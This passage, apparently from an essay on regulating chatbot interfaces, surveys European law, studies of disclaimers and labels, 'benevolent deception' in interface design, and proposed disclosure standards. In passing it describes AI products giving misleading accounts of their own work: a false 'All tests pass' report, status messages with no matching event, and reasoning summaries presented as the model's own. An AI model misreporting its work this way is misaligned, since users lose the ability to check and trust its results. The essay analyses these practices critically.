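European data-protection law has stronger rules about process, but they cover few ordinary chats. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. These copies can be revealing, as the ChatGPT records that Dash and colleagues studied show. A reasoning trace that discusses the user may also be personal data, but no court seems to have decided whether an AI company must hand one over.

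If a company makes an important decision about someone entirely by computer, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in 2025, in a case where a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had actually used the personal data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

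This is in effect a duty of faithfulness, because the explanation has to describe the procedure that produced the decision. A plausible argument written afterwards would not satisfy it. But the duty applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It would cover a bank that let a chatbot reject loan applications, but not a chatbot that advises someone to buy a new boiler.

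Two other European laws restrict deception but add little at present. The Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but only on online platforms and only for practices not already covered by consumer or data-protection law. The AI Act bans deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

It is not settled which regulator should oversee chatbots under these rules. In the three Italian cases, the communications regulator argued that chatbots work like search engines and fall under the Digital Services Act. The competition authority disagreed because a chatbot generates its answers instead of returning a list of links, and added that consumer law would apply either way.

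The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for late 2026. Such a law could ban false displays of process without requiring proof that each one changed a decision, the main obstacle in the extended-thinking case.

### Whether labels and disclaimers work

Most of these rules are based on the assumption that a notice will change what people believe or do. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a disclaimer and two other measures with 400 people. Participants answered difficult logic questions or estimated quantities in pictures, then saw a language model's advice and could change their answers. The measures reduced overreliance but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. People who became more skeptical of all the advice also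 rejected some correct advice.

A warning attached to a particular answer may work better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave most of the participants help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

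These results suggest that the Italian banners will do little to help people spot wrong answers, because the same words appear under right and wrong ones. The banners may still correct the belief that chatbots don't make mistakes. DeepSeek's extra warning on medical, legal and financial answers is more specific, but it depends on the subject, not on how likely the answer is to be wrong.

Labels can also create false beliefs. Altay and Gilardi (2024) labelled some news headlines as AI-generated in a study of almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated these headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether or not they were true. A second experiment suggested that this was because readers assumed an AI had written the whole article without supervision. But a newspaper might use the same label when a journalist had only used AI to polish a draft.

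A label that says who wrote a reasoning summary could be misread in a similar way. Some readers might take "Written by a second AI" to mean that a second AI had checked the answer. "Summary of the model's reasoning, written by another model" makes that mistake less likely, but only a test could show which wording people understand.

### Deception that benefits the user

Some designers would disagree that every false impression needs correcting. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) argue that interfaces often deceive people for their own good, and that researchers should study this openly. One of their examples is an early electronic telephone exchange that sometimes connected callers to a wrong number when it failed to place a call correctly. Callers assumed they had misdialled and tried again, which was less alarming than hearing a dead line.

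"Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction" defines a benevolent deception as one that benefits the user as well as the developer. In Maslych and colleagues' experiment, characters touched their chins while users waited for a reply. This might qualify, since the wait felt shorter and users probably lost nothing by believing for a few seconds that the character was considering their question.

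The definition is hard to apply because the developer usually decides what counts as a benefit. The French arena's replays, which the developers wanted to look live, could have given an outdated answer to a visitor who asked about today's news. The visitor might have accepted that for a faster reply, but the developers could not have asked her without revealing the deception.

Consumer law has no general exception for good intentions, but the materiality requirement protects some well-meant designs. A false impression isn't deceptive in the FTC's sense if it doesn't affect what users choose or do. This protects the token pacer. It gives less protection to deception that benefits people by changing their behavior, such as a false progress message that stops someone from closing the app, because evidence that the message works is also evidence that it is material.

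When a call through the telephone exchange went wrong, the caller knew at once. Many chatbot displays don't make failure this obvious, and someone who accepts a false "All tests pass" may not find out until the software breaks. A reasonable limit would be that benevolent deception must not hide a failure or replace information the user needs to check the result.

### Four possible standards

Existing law mostly applies after a display has misled people, whereas a disclosure standard would specify in advance what companies should show. Designers, users and researchers have suggested parts of several standards, though nobody seems to have proposed them together as a rule for chat products.

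**Status lines must match logged events.** Under this standard, "Searching the web" could appear only while a search was running. In *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)*, Yocco recommends a checklist on which each step changes from "pending" to "complete" when the server reports that the step has finished. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich apply the same idea to the model's reports by proposing to flag claims that no logged action could have verified.

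Meeting the standard would mostly take engineering work. Yocco points out that the screen has to receive an event from the server for every step, while an ordinary loading animation needs only a signal that the system is busy. Under the standard, Claude Code would have to change "almost done thinking" if the message doesn't correspond to an event, but it could keep "Moonwalking" provided that users understand it as decoration.

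Yocco would also replace vague words such as "Working" with detailed updates. A travel assistant, for example, would report that it was checking Lufthansa and United for fares under $600. These details are more useful than "Working" if they are true, but each one could be false, for instance if the assistant searched only one airline or ignored the price limit. A product should therefore show such details only when it can take them from the tool call, and otherwise show "Working".

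One proposal would require every text to be labelled with who or what wrote it. A reply would carry the name of the model that wrote it, and a summary would be labelled as a summary. Anthropic already does part of this by labelling an answer with the model's name after switching models for safety reasons. McCanna's complaint about Claude Code amounts to a request that reasoning be labelled in the same way.

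The label would be easy to add, since it needs only a few words on the screen. It would also show users that a company relies on a cheaper model for some of the work, which may be one reason companies leave it out. It would have changed the screens that still read "GPT-4o" above an answer from GPT-5, and would change the heading "extended thinking". It would not show whether the text is accurate, because a correctly labelled summary can still omit the remark that decided the answer.

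**Full records must be open to users or auditors.** Yocco wants products to keep an audit trail that people can open after the work is finished, since anyone who was away from the screen will have missed the live updates. His example is ChatGPT's memory. Willison asked ChatGPT to put a dog in a pelican costume, and it added a "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. ChatGPT had taken the location from earlier conversations, but at the time it offered no record of this.

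A full record of that image would have listed the remembered location as an input. Full records would also improve on ChatGPT's current list of sources, which may leave out some of what shaped an answer. But they have larger drawbacks than a label. The company has to store more personal data, and Yocco warns that it must remove security tokens and confidential business logic before showing anyone the logs. The user then can't tell what the company removed.

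Auditors could examine more of the records than users can, without making them public. They could check, for instance, how often reasoning summaries keep a trace's statement that a hint influenced the answer. The results could show users how reliable such summaries generally are, but not whether a particular summary is accurate.

**Companies should test what people come to believe from their displays.** The FTC's use of surveys and copy tests is a model for this, although the FTC uses them as evidence in disputes and does not require them before a product is released. Yocco also urges designers to test the wording of status updates with users, but mainly to find out whether it builds trust or causes stress. This differs from testing whether users are misled, because a false message can also build trust.

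A useful test would compare the display with a neutral version, because people bring beliefs of their own:

false belief caused by the display = share who hold it after seeing the display − share who hold it after seeing the neutral version

Suppose 30% of people think the model itself wrote a summary headed "extended thinking", and 20% still think so when the heading reads "Summary by another model". The first display then causes the false belief in 10 in 100 people. A researcher would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A company with a billion users can run a test that large, but it would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the display, and small developers might struggle to do the same.

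This standard would require changes to displays that meet the others. The label "Don't mention this again" may match what the software does and have no disputed author, yet users may still think that ChatGPT will stop using the fact. *Explainable AI in Chat Interfaces*, guidance from the usability consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, gives another reason for testing when it concludes that the explanations in current chat products don't do enough to help people understand the output. It is hard to decide how many misled users are too many, and the FTC doesn't put a number on "significant minority."

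### Ignored notices, clutter and trade secrets

Each of these standards would show more text to people who already ignore much of it. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see too often. It therefore considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases, with reminders for riskier uses such as companion chatbots or financial advice.

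Yocco describes the same problem among insurance underwriters, who may prepare fifty quotes a day. They click a button, answer an email in another tab and come back for the result. If they expect a premium of $500 to $600 and the system returns $550, they accept it without reading anything. If it returns $900, they want to know why, but the explanation has disappeared along with the progress display. Many work out the quote by hand instead.

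This is a good argument against more live messages, but it supports keeping a record that people can open when a result surprises them. The record won't help when a wrong result looks right. An underwriter who expects $550 and gets a mistaken $550 has no reason to open it.

Yocco suggests that a link to the logs builds trust even among people who never click on it, because it shows that the company has nothing to hide. If so, the link carries the same risk as the citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment, which raised trust although participants rarely checked them. A company could gain trust from an audit trail without anyone finding out whether it is accurate. This is a reason for auditors to check a sample of records even when all users can open their own.

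Clutter is a stronger objection to warnings under every answer than to a standard that only replaces one label with another of about the same length. The warnings take up space each time and, on the evidence so far, don't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and competitors could use full reasoning traces to train their own models. European law already has a way to handle conflicts between trade secrets and disclosure. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice held that a company can't refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. The company has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

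A similar arrangement could let auditors examine reasoning traces that companies won't publish. It would be unnecessary for most of the misleading displays described so far, because disclosing which model answered, or that no search took place, gives competitors almost nothing to copy.
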